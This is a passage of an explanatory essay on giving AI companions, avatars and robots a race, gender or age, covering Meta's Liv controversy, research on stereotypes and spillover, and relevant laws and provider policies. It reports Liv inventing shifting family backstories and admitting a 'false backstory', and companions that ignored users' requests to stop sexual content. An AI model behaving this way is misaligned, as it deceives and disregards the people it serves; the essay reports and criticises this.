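Meta launched a character called Liv on Instagram and Facebook in 2023, along with other AI profiles. Liv attracted little attention until January 2025, when Karen Attiah, a Black columnist at the Washington Post, asked it questions and posted screenshots of the replies. She described the exchange in an NPR interview, which Iowa Public Radio published as *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025).

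Liv used phrases such as "spill the tea" and told Attiah that it had a Black father from Georgia and a white mother with Polish and Irish roots. When she asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Attiah found this stereotypical, "very, like, Hallmark card". Meanwhile, Liv told other users that it came from an Italian American family. Futurism reported that Liv also told Attiah it had given another journalist a "false backstory".

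Attiah and other critics called Liv digital blackface, meaning that a company was performing a Black identity online for its own benefit. Liv's replies described its creators as mostly white men, with no Black people among them. This claim spread widely, but Attiah did not treat it as fact. A language model can reliably describe its developers only if its prompt or training text includes that information, and Liv had just given two invented accounts of its family, so it could have invented the development team too.

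Meta removed Liv and 27 other AI profiles on 3 January, while Attiah was still chatting with Liv, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). Fortune (2025) quotes Meta as saying that it was removing the profiles to fix a bug that prevented people from blocking them. Users had complained about this, but the removal came immediately after the outrage, so the bug may not have been the only reason.

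The changing family history suggests that Meta's prompt gave Liv an identity but no fixed past, and that the model generated a new past in each conversation. A longer prompt could have kept the story consistent, but it would not have answered Attiah's main objection. She doubted that hiring more Black developers to make "better Black bots" would answer it either, and she told NPR that she would prefer humans.

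### Should a stated race change anything?

A provider could make a companion behave identically whatever race the user picks. Wang and colleagues argue that this has a drawback, because the standard character is not neutral. It would probably speak standard American English and take the majority's customs for granted. A user who wanted someone with a similar background would get the same companion as everyone else, with a different label.

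The alternative is to let the character vary with the selected identity, which means relying on both the useful knowledge and the stereotypes the model has learned about each group. User satisfaction is not a reliable way to tell the two apart, because several interviewees expected stereotypes and one missed them when they were absent. People also don't always welcome a character that talks like their own group. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that used standard English, and participants described versions with Black or queer slang as "unnatural" and "a mockery".

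Deciding whether a character's race should affect its reply is easier in some cases than in others. If a user asks a Black companion how to look after braids on a beach holiday, an answer written for straight hair is useless. If the user wants advice about an argument with a landlord, the companion's race is no reason for it to be angrier or more apologetic. A provider could let the stated race affect what a character knows but not its temperament. That would not settle cases like Liv's recipes, because they were a kind of knowledge and Attiah had asked about them.

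## Do these appearances change how users treat real people?

Liv repeated stereotypes that people already held. Critics also fear the reverse, that users who get used to a submissive female or Asian character will begin to expect submission from real women or Asian people.

In *The Rise of Gendered AI and Its Troubling Repercussions* (2019), UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, argued that voice assistants could affect how users treat real women. Most leading assistants, including Siri and Alexa, then had female voices by default and obeyed orders whatever the user's tone. The sociologist Safiya Umoja Noble called the commands people bark at them "powerful socialization tools" that teach people, especially children, that women should respond on demand. UNESCO cited a possible explanation from Calvin Lai, who studies unconscious bias, that the more often people encounter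 "woman" and "assistant" together, the more they see real women as assistants and penalise women who do not act like assistants.

Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that because a female AI companion is always accommodating and attuned to the user's mood, users may come to find the same behaviour desirable in a human partner. They also argue that AI companions reproduce racial stereotypes of service. Films and advertisements have long shown Asian characters as efficient, docile and slightly mechanical, and a companion app can sell a girlfriend based on the same stereotype.

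The strongest claim is that people who repeatedly command an obedient machine that looks or sounds like a woman, or like a member of a subordinated group, learn to expect obedience from real women or members of that group. By 2019, Siri alone was in active use on more than half a billion devices, so even a tiny effect on each user could matter.

The race, gender or age given to an avatar or robot can change how users treat real people only if users see the machine as belonging to that group and learn something from dealing with it. They must then apply the lesson to real people and act on it.

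### Do users see a woman and give her orders?

The experiments in earlier sections leave little doubt that many users read a gender into a voice, a name or a face. That perceived gender also affects how they react when someone mistreats a machine. In one experiment, 417 people each watched one of four videos of the same abusive scene. The victim was either a human actor or a small robot, with either masculine or feminine cues. Viewers' distress was related to the victim's apparent gender and to their own hostility to women.

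People can see a machine as female without mistaking it for a woman. UNESCO cites a survey in which 8.3% of people said they could name a female leader in technology. Only half of those could name one, and a quarter of the names were Siri or Alexa. So about 1% of everyone surveyed named a voice assistant, and some of them may have been joking.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of 250,000 conversations with AI and found that 81.5% were blunt, meaning that users gave terse commands without softening them. Only 0.9% were rude. The conversations were not specifically with female characters, so they don't show whether users give more commands to a female voice. Teenagers may behave worse. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) describes an American study from 2008 in which over 40% of what pupils aged 14 and 15 wrote to a text-based tutor was inappropriate,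 including insults and sexual language.

Companions vary in how obedient they are, so not every user learns to expect obedience. Diverting Hate, a nonprofit that works against online radicalisation, tested three apps for *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*. In one scenario, its researchers told each companion in eight steps that it had no personality, opinions or limits of its own. The characters on Character.AI and CrushOn.AI agreed to everything, but Kindroid's replied, "I'm not yours to own." Muldoon and Parke also cite about 800 reviews in which Replika users complained that their companion introduced sexual content and ignored requests to stop.

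### Do users apply the lesson to people?

UNESCO's main evidence for this step is Lai's general point about association, which comes from research on unconscious biases rather than on users of voice assistants. The report says this "demonstrates" that technology can widen gender inequality. But it also recommends that researchers examine how far the gender of digital assistants influences the behaviour of men and women, and its argument depends on the answer.

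Some evidence suggests that machines can affect people's moral standards. In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues cite research in which a robot's response to an immoral request changed how people applied moral rules. They also describe a Japanese experiment in which people who watched a person pick up litter became less inclined to litter, while people who watched a robot do it felt less guilty about littering. The robot's observers may have concluded that cleaning up was its job.

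Users may similarly keep separate rules for machines and people. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* cites research suggesting that children see voice assistants as morally inferior to humans. A child who holds that view could order Alexa about all day and still say "please" to a teacher. Some parents suspect otherwise, including one who complained in a widely shared blog post that the Amazon Echo was "turning my kid into an asshole". Amazon later offered a children's version that can be set to ignore requests without a polite word. But the parent's complaint was about manners in general, and a male voice that obeyed just as readily might have had the same effect.

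The parents' worry also appears in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), where 20 of 24 adults disapproved of people being rude to a rude robot, mainly because it might affect the rude person or others. One explained that bystanders would conclude that the person "is not a nice person in general". This differs from spillover, because someone who shouts at Alexa may already have been in the habit of shouting at people.

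Users may distinguish less sharply between machine and person when the machine is a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study that followed users over time and found that those who saw their companion as more humanlike later reported that it had more influence on how they dealt with people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users had trouble telling memories of chats apart from ordinary memories. A user who remembers a companion's behaviour much as they remember a former girlfriend's may also draw similar conclusions from it.

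### What companion users say about their relationships

In interviews reported in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), some users compared real partners with an AI partner that always approved of them, and found disagreement and compromise harder to bear. Participants in *If I Can See You* (2026), who were imagining a companion with a visible body rather than describing one they had used, expected it to make this worse. One thought real relationships would seem "rather flawed compared to it", and another said that hearing only a voice at least reminds the user that no human is there.

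A companion's constant approval, rather than its appearance, could explain all of these comparisons. A woman whose male companion never argues might become impatient with her husband for the same reason. To attribute the effect to the companion's apparent gender or race, researchers would have to show that users' expectations of one group changed more than their expectations of another.

Users can also carry over a role they play themselves. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* wrote, "I am starting to resemble my characters more than I feel comfortable with." This is a reason to study the roles users play as well as the companions they pick, because someone who spends months playing a master with a servant is practising that role.

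But some of what users carry over is welcome. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that the confidence users gained with a chatbot often carried over to people, and one user said a companion had eased their anxiety about going out in public. About a third of users in that study reported negative consequences, such as shame about the relationship. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, eight interviewees saw AI relationships as a complement to human ones.

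Studies lasting several weeks or months provide somewhat better evidence, but they measure other outcomes. The attachment review describes a six-week trial in which a companion reduced loneliness and strengthened people's sense of connection to their university, compared with no intervention. Other research raises the concern that companions worsen social skills or replace human company, but the strongest of these studies, a four-week randomised trial and a survey that followed people for 12 months, had no comparison group without AI. How much people socialise and how connected they feel are also poor measures of how a man treats a female colleague.

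Diverting Hate draws a comparison with pornography, arguing that what a generation watched led to the rise in non-consensual strangulation during sex. It is unclear from the rise alone how much pornography contributed, because other things changed over the same years. Sexualised video game characters are another possible comparison, but an imperfect one, because players usually control or fight them, whereas an AI companion talks back, remembers the user and claims to love them. If these characters had little or no effect on how players treat real people, a companion's appearance alone would be less likely to have one, but months of intimate conversation still might.

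### Can friendly contact reduce prejudice?

If users learn from machines, they could also learn something good. Psychologists have found that friendly contact with members of another group tends to reduce people's prejudice against that group, and sometimes against groups they have not met. A Turkish research team tested whether talking with a robot could also reduce prejudice.

In the first experiment, 52 students talked with the humanoid robot Pepper, renamed Doğa, a gender-neutral name. The student and the robot took turns answering five personal questions each, while a researcher in another room controlled the robot. Another 51 students did not meet a robot. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt towards social robots and 15 other groups.

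The conversation made students warmer towards social robots, by the equivalent of a d of about 0.47. It made almost no difference to how they felt about people:

| Groups rated | After talking with the robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feminists; LGBTQI, homeless, elderly and disabled people | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| Germans, Spaniards, Jews, Asians and vegetarians | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| Syrian refugees, Afghan refugees and criminals | 34.3 | 34.1 |

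None of these differences was significant, but with about 50 students in each condition, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about ten points.

The researchers nevertheless report indirect effects. The conversation made students warmer towards robots, and students who felt warmer towards robots also felt warmer towards some of the human groups. But the researchers randomly assigned only the conversation, so the link between warmth towards robots and warmth towards people may exist simply because some students rate everyone generously.

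The second experiment, with 148 people from the wider community, added a group who sat in the same room as the robot without talking to it. Talking to the robot increased trust in robots and sympathy for them, but again had no overall effect on attitudes to people. This time the indirect effects were in opposite directions, because greater sympathy for robots went with warmer feelings towards groups such as elderly and disabled people, while greater trust in robots went with cooler feelings towards them.

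So a friendly conversation with a robot can improve attitudes to robots without measurably changing attitudes to people. This is weak evidence that attitudes to robots, good or bad, don't easily carry over to people. It is weak because each person had only one conversation and Pepper did not look like a member of any of the human groups. A robot that looked like an elderly woman might have had more effect on attitudes to elderly women.

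### Robots that answer sexist abuse

A provider could also make a female-looking machine behave unlike the stereotype. In 2017, journalists at Quartz found that Siri answered "You're a bitch" with "I'd blush if I could", and that it told a user to stop only after eight sexual remarks in a row. By April 2019, Siri answered the same insult by saying it didn't know how to respond.

In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), Winkle, Melsión and colleagues tested stronger replies on 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15. The pupils watched a video in which Sara, a robot head with a female face, voice and name, encouraged two young people to study robotics. Sara said it would especially like to work with girls because "the future is too important to be left to men". A young man then insulted it. In the version for older pupils, he added that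 girls should be in the kitchen.

Each pupil saw one of three endings. In the first, Sara said "I won't respond to that", a reply Siri gave in 2020. In the second, Sara argued that teams with a balance of men and women make better robots. In the third, Sara called the young man an idiot and said it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Girls found the robot more credible when it argued back, while boys found it about equally credible in every version. Winkle and colleagues also report less gender bias among boys. They measured this by asking questions before and after the video, such as whether girls find computer science harder than boys do. In their later paper, they say more cautiously that the reasoned reply "may have" reduced this bias.

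Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring an effect on attitudes to real women and girls, and the effect was good. But the pupils answered straight after a short video, so nobody knows whether the change lasted or affected how boys treated girls in class. Only the reasoned reply gave the pupils an argument for including girls, and that argument alone might have persuaded them. The experiment had no male robot, so it cannot show that a female one worked better.

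The follow-up showed the same scene to 225 adults in Sweden, the United States and Japan. The robot was more credible when it broke the norm that women should be polite. This held in all three countries, for both men and women, and regardless of participants' earlier gender biases. The result should reassure providers who fear customers will reject a female character that objects to abuse, but a more credible robot doesn't necessarily make anyone less sexist. Customers may also react differently when the objection is aimed at them. In the 2020 experiment described earlier, men disliked a female robot that bluntly refused a dubious request.

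Researchers disagree about how such a robot should respond to abuse. Winkle and colleagues cite Korean work in which abusers felt the most guilt when chatbots responded with empathy, nearly always including an apology. They object that a female character who apologises to her abuser could teach onlookers the stereotype UNESCO criticised. The response that works best on the abuser might therefore be wrong to use in front of a classroom.

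Recommendations also differ on whether to use a female character at all. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that designers should start from the goal of challenging stereotypes, and may use conventional gender cues to do it. UNESCO would rather explore voices that are neither male nor female. It praises Kai, a text-based banking chatbot with no stated gender that tells users to stop harassing it. Kai doesn't present a woman as a servant, but it also cannot show a woman refusing that role. The evidence on neutral designs also suggests that some users will assign it a gender anyway.

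### How to test the strongest claim

None of the studies described here directly tests whether commanding a female-looking machine makes people treat real women worse. Researchers could test this by giving people an obedient assistant with a female or male voice for a month, then observing how they treat a human helper, who would be a woman for half of the participants and a man for the rest.

If the claim is right, the female voice will make people more demanding towards the female helper in particular. If both voices made people curt with both helpers, the cause would be the habit of giving orders, and changing the voice would not help. A control group with no assistant would show whether behaviour had changed at all. The same design would work for race, varying a companion's apparent ethnicity instead of the assistant's voice.

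Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting a d of 0.2 in a simple comparison takes about 390 people per group, but this experiment would compare the voice's effect on how people treat women with its effect on how they treat men. Subtracting one estimated effect from the other doubles the variance, so each of the four combinations of voice and helper would need about 780 people, for a total of more than 3,100. Having each person deal with both helpers would reduce that number.

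Apple unintentionally created a rougher comparison by giving Siri different default voices in different languages. In 2019, the default was female in 17 of Siri's 21 languages and male in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. Researchers could check whether attitudes to women changed differently where the default was male. But many other things also changed in those countries, so the result would be suggestive at best.

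### Objecting to the depiction itself

Some critics object to these characters for reasons that do not depend on any effect on users. The writer Ian Bogost, whom UNESCO quotes, described Alexa as "software, made a woman, made a servant". By then Amazon had programmed Alexa to call itself a feminist and to stop playing along with abuse, but Bogost thought the basic design was still sexist. Karen Attiah's complaint that Liv was a company's performance of a Black woman also did not depend on what Liv's other users went on to do.

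Muldoon and Parke make a similar objection to selling race as a product feature. They argue that companies that offer agreeable characters in a range of ethnicities borrow people's identities for profit and let users enjoy them without the responsibilities of a real relationship. They cite Parke's 2021 survey of 222 computer-generated influencers on Instagram, only three of which (1.4%) presented as White. They describe such diversity as "curated for comfort, not challenge".

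Taken strictly, this objection would apply to any menu of skin tones, including the wider choice of looks that other critics want. A menu with only White faces would probably be no better. The objection is more persuasive when it covers a character's behavior as well as its appearance. An Asian companion designed to express its own opinions is easier to defend than one that a company advertises as exotic and compliant.

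Evidence about spillover could not settle this argument. If a large trial found that obedient female assistants had no effect on how men treat women, UNESCO's prediction would be wrong, but Bogost could still find Alexa insulting. People who think a depiction wrongs someone only if it has bad effects would have no reason to object. Others would compare such an assistant to a racist joke, which can be demeaning even if it doesn't change how anyone who hears it treats people. That comparison fits a receptionist robot that every hotel guest sees better than it fits a companion that one person keeps on a phone.

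## What do laws and company rules already restrict?

None of the main AI laws in the EU, China, California or New York forbids a provider to offer a choice of adult race or gender, or a buyer to make one. A hotel in any of these places can buy a female receptionist robot because its manager thinks reception is women's work. Other jurisdictions may be stricter. These laws mostly restrict what a machine does to its users, and whether the users know that it is a machine. Which of them apply depends more on the machine's job than on its looks:

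| Rule | In force since | Companion app | Customer-service avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act: duty to disclose AI | 2 August 2026 | Covered | Covered |
| China: measures on humanlike AI services | 15 July 2026 | Covered | Exempt unless it keeps up an emotional relationship |
| California: companion chatbot law (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Covered | Exempt if it only does customer service |
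| New York: synthetic performer law | 9 June 2026 | Only in advertisements | Only in advertisements |

### Telling users that it is a machine

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, AI companions and avatars among the systems covered.

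A robot with visible mechanical parts is easier to recognise as a machine than one that closely imitates a human, so its looks affect whether the exception for obvious cases applies. The European Commission wants to limit the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". It also rules the exception out where the public includes people who are less likely to recognise the machine, such as children or the elderly. A provider could hardly rely on the exception for a lifelike robot in a hotel lobby, and relying on it for a plastic one would still be risky.

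One clear notice before the first conversation is usually enough. Companions will probably need periodic reminders as well, because their users may become attached, so some popular apps may have to change. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found only a fixed notice, shown at sign-up and at the bottom of the chat. The same team ran the study of five popular apps described earlier. Linky did not distinguish human users' messages from AI characters' messages, and Paradot gave its characters a job and a home city, as on a dating app. The team did its testing before the duty took effect.

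The duty is only to disclose that the machine is AI. An online shop that shows each customer whichever face sells best can comply by labelling the face as AI, without mentioning how it chose that face.

### Manipulation and vulnerable users

Article 5 of the AI Act bans two practices that could involve a machine's appearance. One is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other is exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

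The shop that used a young woman's face to sell to two more customers in 100 would almost certainly stay within the law, because buying an extra jar of skin cream is not significant harm. The case would be stronger against a company that gave a companion the face of an 85-year-old widower's late wife and then used the companion to persuade him to hand over his savings. Even then, the offence would be exploiting his age, and the face would only be part of the evidence.

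DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argue that the AI Act's "significant harm" test often excludes psychological harm. The Act's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles) do mention harm to psychological health, but such harm is difficult to prove in practice. A user who has slowly become dependent on an AI companion would have to show that a particular technique caused the dependence.

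Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face scan, to infer an individual's race. A hotel avatar that scanned each guest and then took on the guest's apparent race would probably break this rule, unless the scan was a strictly necessary and minor part of another service. The ban does not cover gender or age, so the avatar could match those if the hotel told guests about the scanning. The hotel could also ask guests which avatar they would like.

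### China

China's Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services, translated in full into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa, apply to services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists customer service among the areas covered, but Article 2 of the measures exempts customer service that involves no continuing emotional interaction. The same U1 robot could therefore be covered in a buyer's home but exempt in one of Yongda's car showrooms.

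Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or flatter them so much that they become dependent. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Article 8 prohibits content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination. This would rule out a character that insulted an ethnic group, but providers could still let users choose a character's skin tone.

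The December 2025 draft would have banned services that imitate the relatives of elderly users. The final measures only require providers to guide elderly users and warn them prominently of the risks. UBTECH's plan to give older people robots modelled on absent family members would have conflicted with the draft, but the final measures do not ban it.

A provider must carry out a safety assessment before launching a service, and again if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The list of topics the assessment must cover includes training data, users' ages and responses to emergencies, but not the characters' appearance. App stores must check that providers have done the assessment, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

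Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about a fifth of the price of one male U1 Ultra. It applies only if someone's life or health has been harmed. An order to suspend the service would threaten a large company much more.

### California and New York

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it must publish that protocol. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must give the user a reminder every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

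Under SB 243, users injured by an operator's violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They could not sue over a stereotyped character alone, because the law sets no requirements for a character's race, gender or apparent age.

New York law requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a synthetic performer, which is a computer-generated figure that seems to be a human performer but is not recognisable as a real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Because the law requires only disclosure, a clothing company could replace all its Black models with generated ones and comply by adding a label. The law may also cover sales avatars, because recommending a product in a live chat is arguably advertising, though resetting a password is not.

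### Workers, machines and customers

Employment discrimination law protects people who work or apply for work. In 1971, a US appeals court ruled that Pan Am could not refuse to hire men as flight attendants because passengers preferred women. An airline buying cabin robots could order only female ones for the same reason, because a robot is not a job applicant.

Employment law still protects people who work on or near avatars and robots. When a company hires an actor to voice an avatar, US law lets it choose by sex if the job genuinely requires it, but not by race. A Black employee who has to hear colleagues shout racist abuse at a dark-skinned robot every day might have a harassment claim.

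Discrimination laws also protect customers. Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination by businesses that serve the public. In the United States, Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans it in hotels and restaurants on grounds of race, colour, religion or national origin, but not sex. The robot's face alone would seldom break these laws, because every guest meets the same one. The hotel would run a greater legal risk if the robot treated some guests worse than others. In Britain, a robot receptionist that often misunderstood guests with Nigerian accents could amount to indirect discrimination, unless the hotel could justify using it.

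Matching avatars to customers by race carries a less obvious legal risk. Britain's Equality Act counts racial segregation as less favourable treatment, even if the service is equally good. A British hotel that automatically sent Black guests to a Black avatar and White guests to a White one might therefore face a claim. It would run much less legal risk if it let guests choose their avatar.

These laws are poorly suited to Paradot's higher prices for white skin. Every customer pays the same price for the same skin tone, so the app does not openly charge one race more than another. If users tend to choose characters like themselves, the customers who pay more are mostly White. The people with the best reason to object are those whose skin colour the app sells for less, and they may not be customers.

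### Stereotypes in advertising

Since June 2019, the UK's advertising codes have banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the codes, banned two advertisements when it first applied the rule. One, for Philadelphia cream cheese, showed fathers so distracted by food that they lost track of their babies. The other, for Volkswagen, showed men as astronauts and an athlete while a woman sat beside a pram.

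The ASA's guidance still allows advertisers to show glamorous people, or a woman doing the shopping. UBTECH's video of a male robot in a suit and a female one having her make-up done would be borderline if it ran in Britain. The make-up scene would probably be acceptable alone, but its contrast with the male robot resembles the contrast in the Volkswagen advertisement.

The codes also require advertisers to take particular care not to cause offence on grounds such as race, and EU law bars discrimination by sex, race or age in television and online video advertising. But these rules cover only advertisements, so a company could withdraw a video that showed only female robots as receptionists and still sell only female receptionist robots. The ASA cannot fine advertisers. It relies mostly on publicity and on media companies refusing to run the advertisement, although it can refer persistent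 offenders to other authorities.

### Sexualised childlike characters

The law is strictest about sexualised characters that look like children. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, both in force since 2 December. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, even if it is wholly synthetic. It applies to systems designed for this purpose and to those that foreseeably produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

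The ban uses the definition in an older EU directive, which covers realistic images of children and depictions of people who appear to be under 18. So listing a character with a child's body as 22 would not make sexual images of it safe to generate. The word "realistic" makes it less clear whether the ban covers cartoons, which matters because most of the companion apps in the Brigham sample had cartoon characters. UK law goes further and makes it a crime to possess pornographic drawings or cartoons of children.

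Some countries have separate laws for physical objects. Germany has banned the sale and possession of childlike sex dolls since 2021, and Australia has banned possession since 2019. Some US states, including Florida and Tennessee, have similar bans. These laws cover only objects with a sexual purpose, so a school can still buy a small robot with large eyes and a high voice.

Company rules on apparent age can be looser than the law on sexual images. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the app requires every character to be presented as 16 or older. A 16-year-old is a child under the EU directive, so following this rule would not make sexual images of such a character legal. The couple review flagged content themselves.

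### Using a real person's face

The second new EU ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It does not apply to invented people, so an app may still generate nude pictures of a fictional adult of any race. The AI Act also exempts personal use, so it does not cover a private user who makes a nude picture of a colleague without consent, though national criminal law may apply.

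According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that the companion app Linky earned $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month. A small company that earned that much every month for a year, and had no other income, would face a maximum fine of about $590,000 rather than €35 million.

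Other laws cover likenesses that are not sexual. New York requires a person's written consent before a company uses their picture or voice in advertising or trade. China's Civil Code protects any recognisable image of a particular person, and it expressly includes sculpture. A robot's silicone face should therefore count, even if the maker changed a few features. After someone dies, their spouse, children and parents can enforce the right. A family could approve a robot modelled on a dead relative, but parents who wanted a copy of an adult son living abroad would need his consent.

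The Beijing Internet Court has already applied these rights to a companion app. Users had created companions with a celebrity's name and face, and the company argued that the users were responsible. The court held the company liable because it had designed the service around such characters and encouraged users to make them. A Chinese draft on "digital humans" would require explicit consent to use anyone's likeness or voice, according to China Daily's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*. Consultation on the draft closed in May 2026.

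### What companies' own rules cover

Sellers of business avatars tend to check consent before they copy a face. Synthesia and HeyGen, which make talking avatars for company videos, both ask the person depicted to record their consent. Companion apps mostly wait for complaints, which works badly because a woman whose former boyfriend has copied her face into a private chat will probably never find out. Indicator reports that of the 30 apps Brigham and colleagues examined, 14 let users upload a picture of a real person and three accepted a recorded voice. The researchers also found almost 150 advertisements on Meta's platforms for companions resembling "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't".

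Robot makers have written rules about who may use their robots and for what purposes. UBTECH restricts the U1 to adults, and SoftBank's 2015 terms for Pepper prohibited using it for sexual or indecent purposes. Neither rule limits the race or gender a buyer may choose.

The app stores could set a common standard for companion apps, since Apple and Google decide which apps most people can install. Apple's guidelines ban discriminatory content, including on race and gender, and require apps with user-made content to filter it and handle complaints. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. A reviewer could apply Apple's ban to a character that repeats racist jokes, but neither company tells developers which skin tones to offer or how to price them. All five apps the Dublin team examined, including Paradot, were still available in Google's store.

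The apps' terms make it harder for users to rely on the law. Replika's and Paradot's terms are governed by Californian law, Nomi's by Maryland law, and Linky's privacy policy by Singaporean law. Such clauses generally cannot remove the consumer protection that Europeans have at home, but users may not know that. The AI Accountability Lab found that only Replika had appointed the EU representative that data protection law requires.

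Users' choices of appearance are also personal data. In their study summary, *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno point out that the gender someone wants in a companion can reveal their sexual orientation. EU law gives such information special protection, yet the companion apps Linky and Nomi said they could use personal data for "any purpose".

Regulators have acted under data protection law. Italy's regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly for inadequate age checks, and published a preliminary decision against Character.AI in July 2026. Neither case was about stereotypes or the characters' looks.

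### Proposals for new rules

The AI Accountability Lab wants the EU to classify companion apps as "high-risk" under the AI Act, and the UK to pass a similar law. Providers would then have to assess risks, report serious incidents and monitor their products after launch. The lab also proposes warnings triggered by the length or intensity of a conversation, since users stop noticing a fixed label. It thinks regulators could do much without new laws by enforcing existing rules on privacy and consumer protection.

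Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and focused on psychological harm. They want the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms even when nobody is physically hurt. They also propose stronger age checks, limits on sexualised conversations with minors, and liability rules that make it easier for victims to prove their case and claim compensation.

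Both groups also hope the Digital Fairness Act will help. The European Commission was still preparing this consumer law when they wrote. The Dublin lab lists stereotyping as a problem consumer law should address, but does not propose a rule about which races or genders an app may offer. BEUC and the clinic propose banning AI from impersonating licensed professionals, which is the closest either group comes to regulating an adult character's appearance. Depending on the wording, the ban could stop an app from giving a companion a white coat and calling it a doctor, whatever its apparent race or gender.

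## What limits should providers set?

Because the law leaves an adult character's race and gender almost entirely to providers, each provider needs a policy of its own. There are four main candidates:

- Free choice: adults can have any look that is not illegal.
- Guided choice: the range is just as wide, but the menu starts from a neutral look, and the provider sells no ready-made characters that pair a race or gender with a stereotyped role or temperament.
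- Limits by setting: the rules are stricter where users did not choose the machine.
- No options: the provider offers no racial or gender options at all.

### Free choice

Many companion apps already allow almost free choice, since users can describe nearly any character. None of the researchers and critics discussed here defends free choice as a policy. Bartneck and Obadia told Scientific American that people make too much of robots' race, which gives providers a reason to worry less about the options they offer, but neither argued for leaving every decision to the buyer.

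The best argument for letting users choose freely is autonomy. Nobody has to justify the race of their friends or of the characters in a story they write, and a companion resembles both. A provider that refused some requests would also have to guess users' motives. A request for a young Black woman could come from a Black man who misses his sister or from someone who wants a servant to bully, and both would choose the same settings. No experiment has directly tested the critics' main fear, that such characters make users treat real people worse.

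Critics can object that the people depicted never agreed to be used this way. A defender can reply that those people never see the private conversations, and that a daydream about a stranger does not wrong the stranger. But this reply covers only what users do in private. Paradot's higher prices for white skin are insulting no matter what users do with the app. A provider could therefore leave private use unrestricted and still limit how it prices, arranges and advertises the options.

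### Guided choice

Several sources have proposed parts of this policy, but none proposes all of it. UNESCO recommended more gender-neutral default voices, as Marketplace's *Should robots have a gender or ethnicity?* (2020) reports. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on feminist robotics, recommends neutral designs with customisable voices, including a non-binary or gender-fluid option. Barfield argues for a range of ethnicities because one design for everyone cannot be inclusive, and she asks whether Hispanic or Muslim users would prefer a robot that seemed similar to them.

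The policy's main attraction is that it offers people familiar characters without selling stereotypes. A user could still build a shy, obedient Asian girlfriend by choosing each trait separately, but the provider would not offer her as a ready-made character or make a character shy because the user chose "Asian".

The roboticist Ayanna Howard, who co-wrote the 2018 criticism of the shooter-bias study, thinks developers should not give robots an ethnicity. She told Marketplace that people in Silicon Valley would end up defining what it means to be Indian, and that no robot can embody all the nuances of belonging to an ethnic group. Meta's Liv, whose family history changed, is a good example of what worries her. But her objection is stronger against scripted culture than against skin tone, because a provider can offer an avatar with brown skin without inventing an Indian childhood for it.

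Some feminist roboticists would rather use gender cues than remove them. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* suggests starting from the norms that people expect a robot to follow and asking which ones to challenge. One result is a female-looking robot that argues back against sexist abuse. But the paper also describes a 2022 study by Galatolo and colleagues in which a robot challenged gender stereotypes, and the results suggested that male-looking robots might be more persuasive. A provider that picked the most effective messenger might therefore choose a male-looking robot to argue for women's equality, which would reinforce the idea that men are the ones worth listening to.

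### Limits by setting

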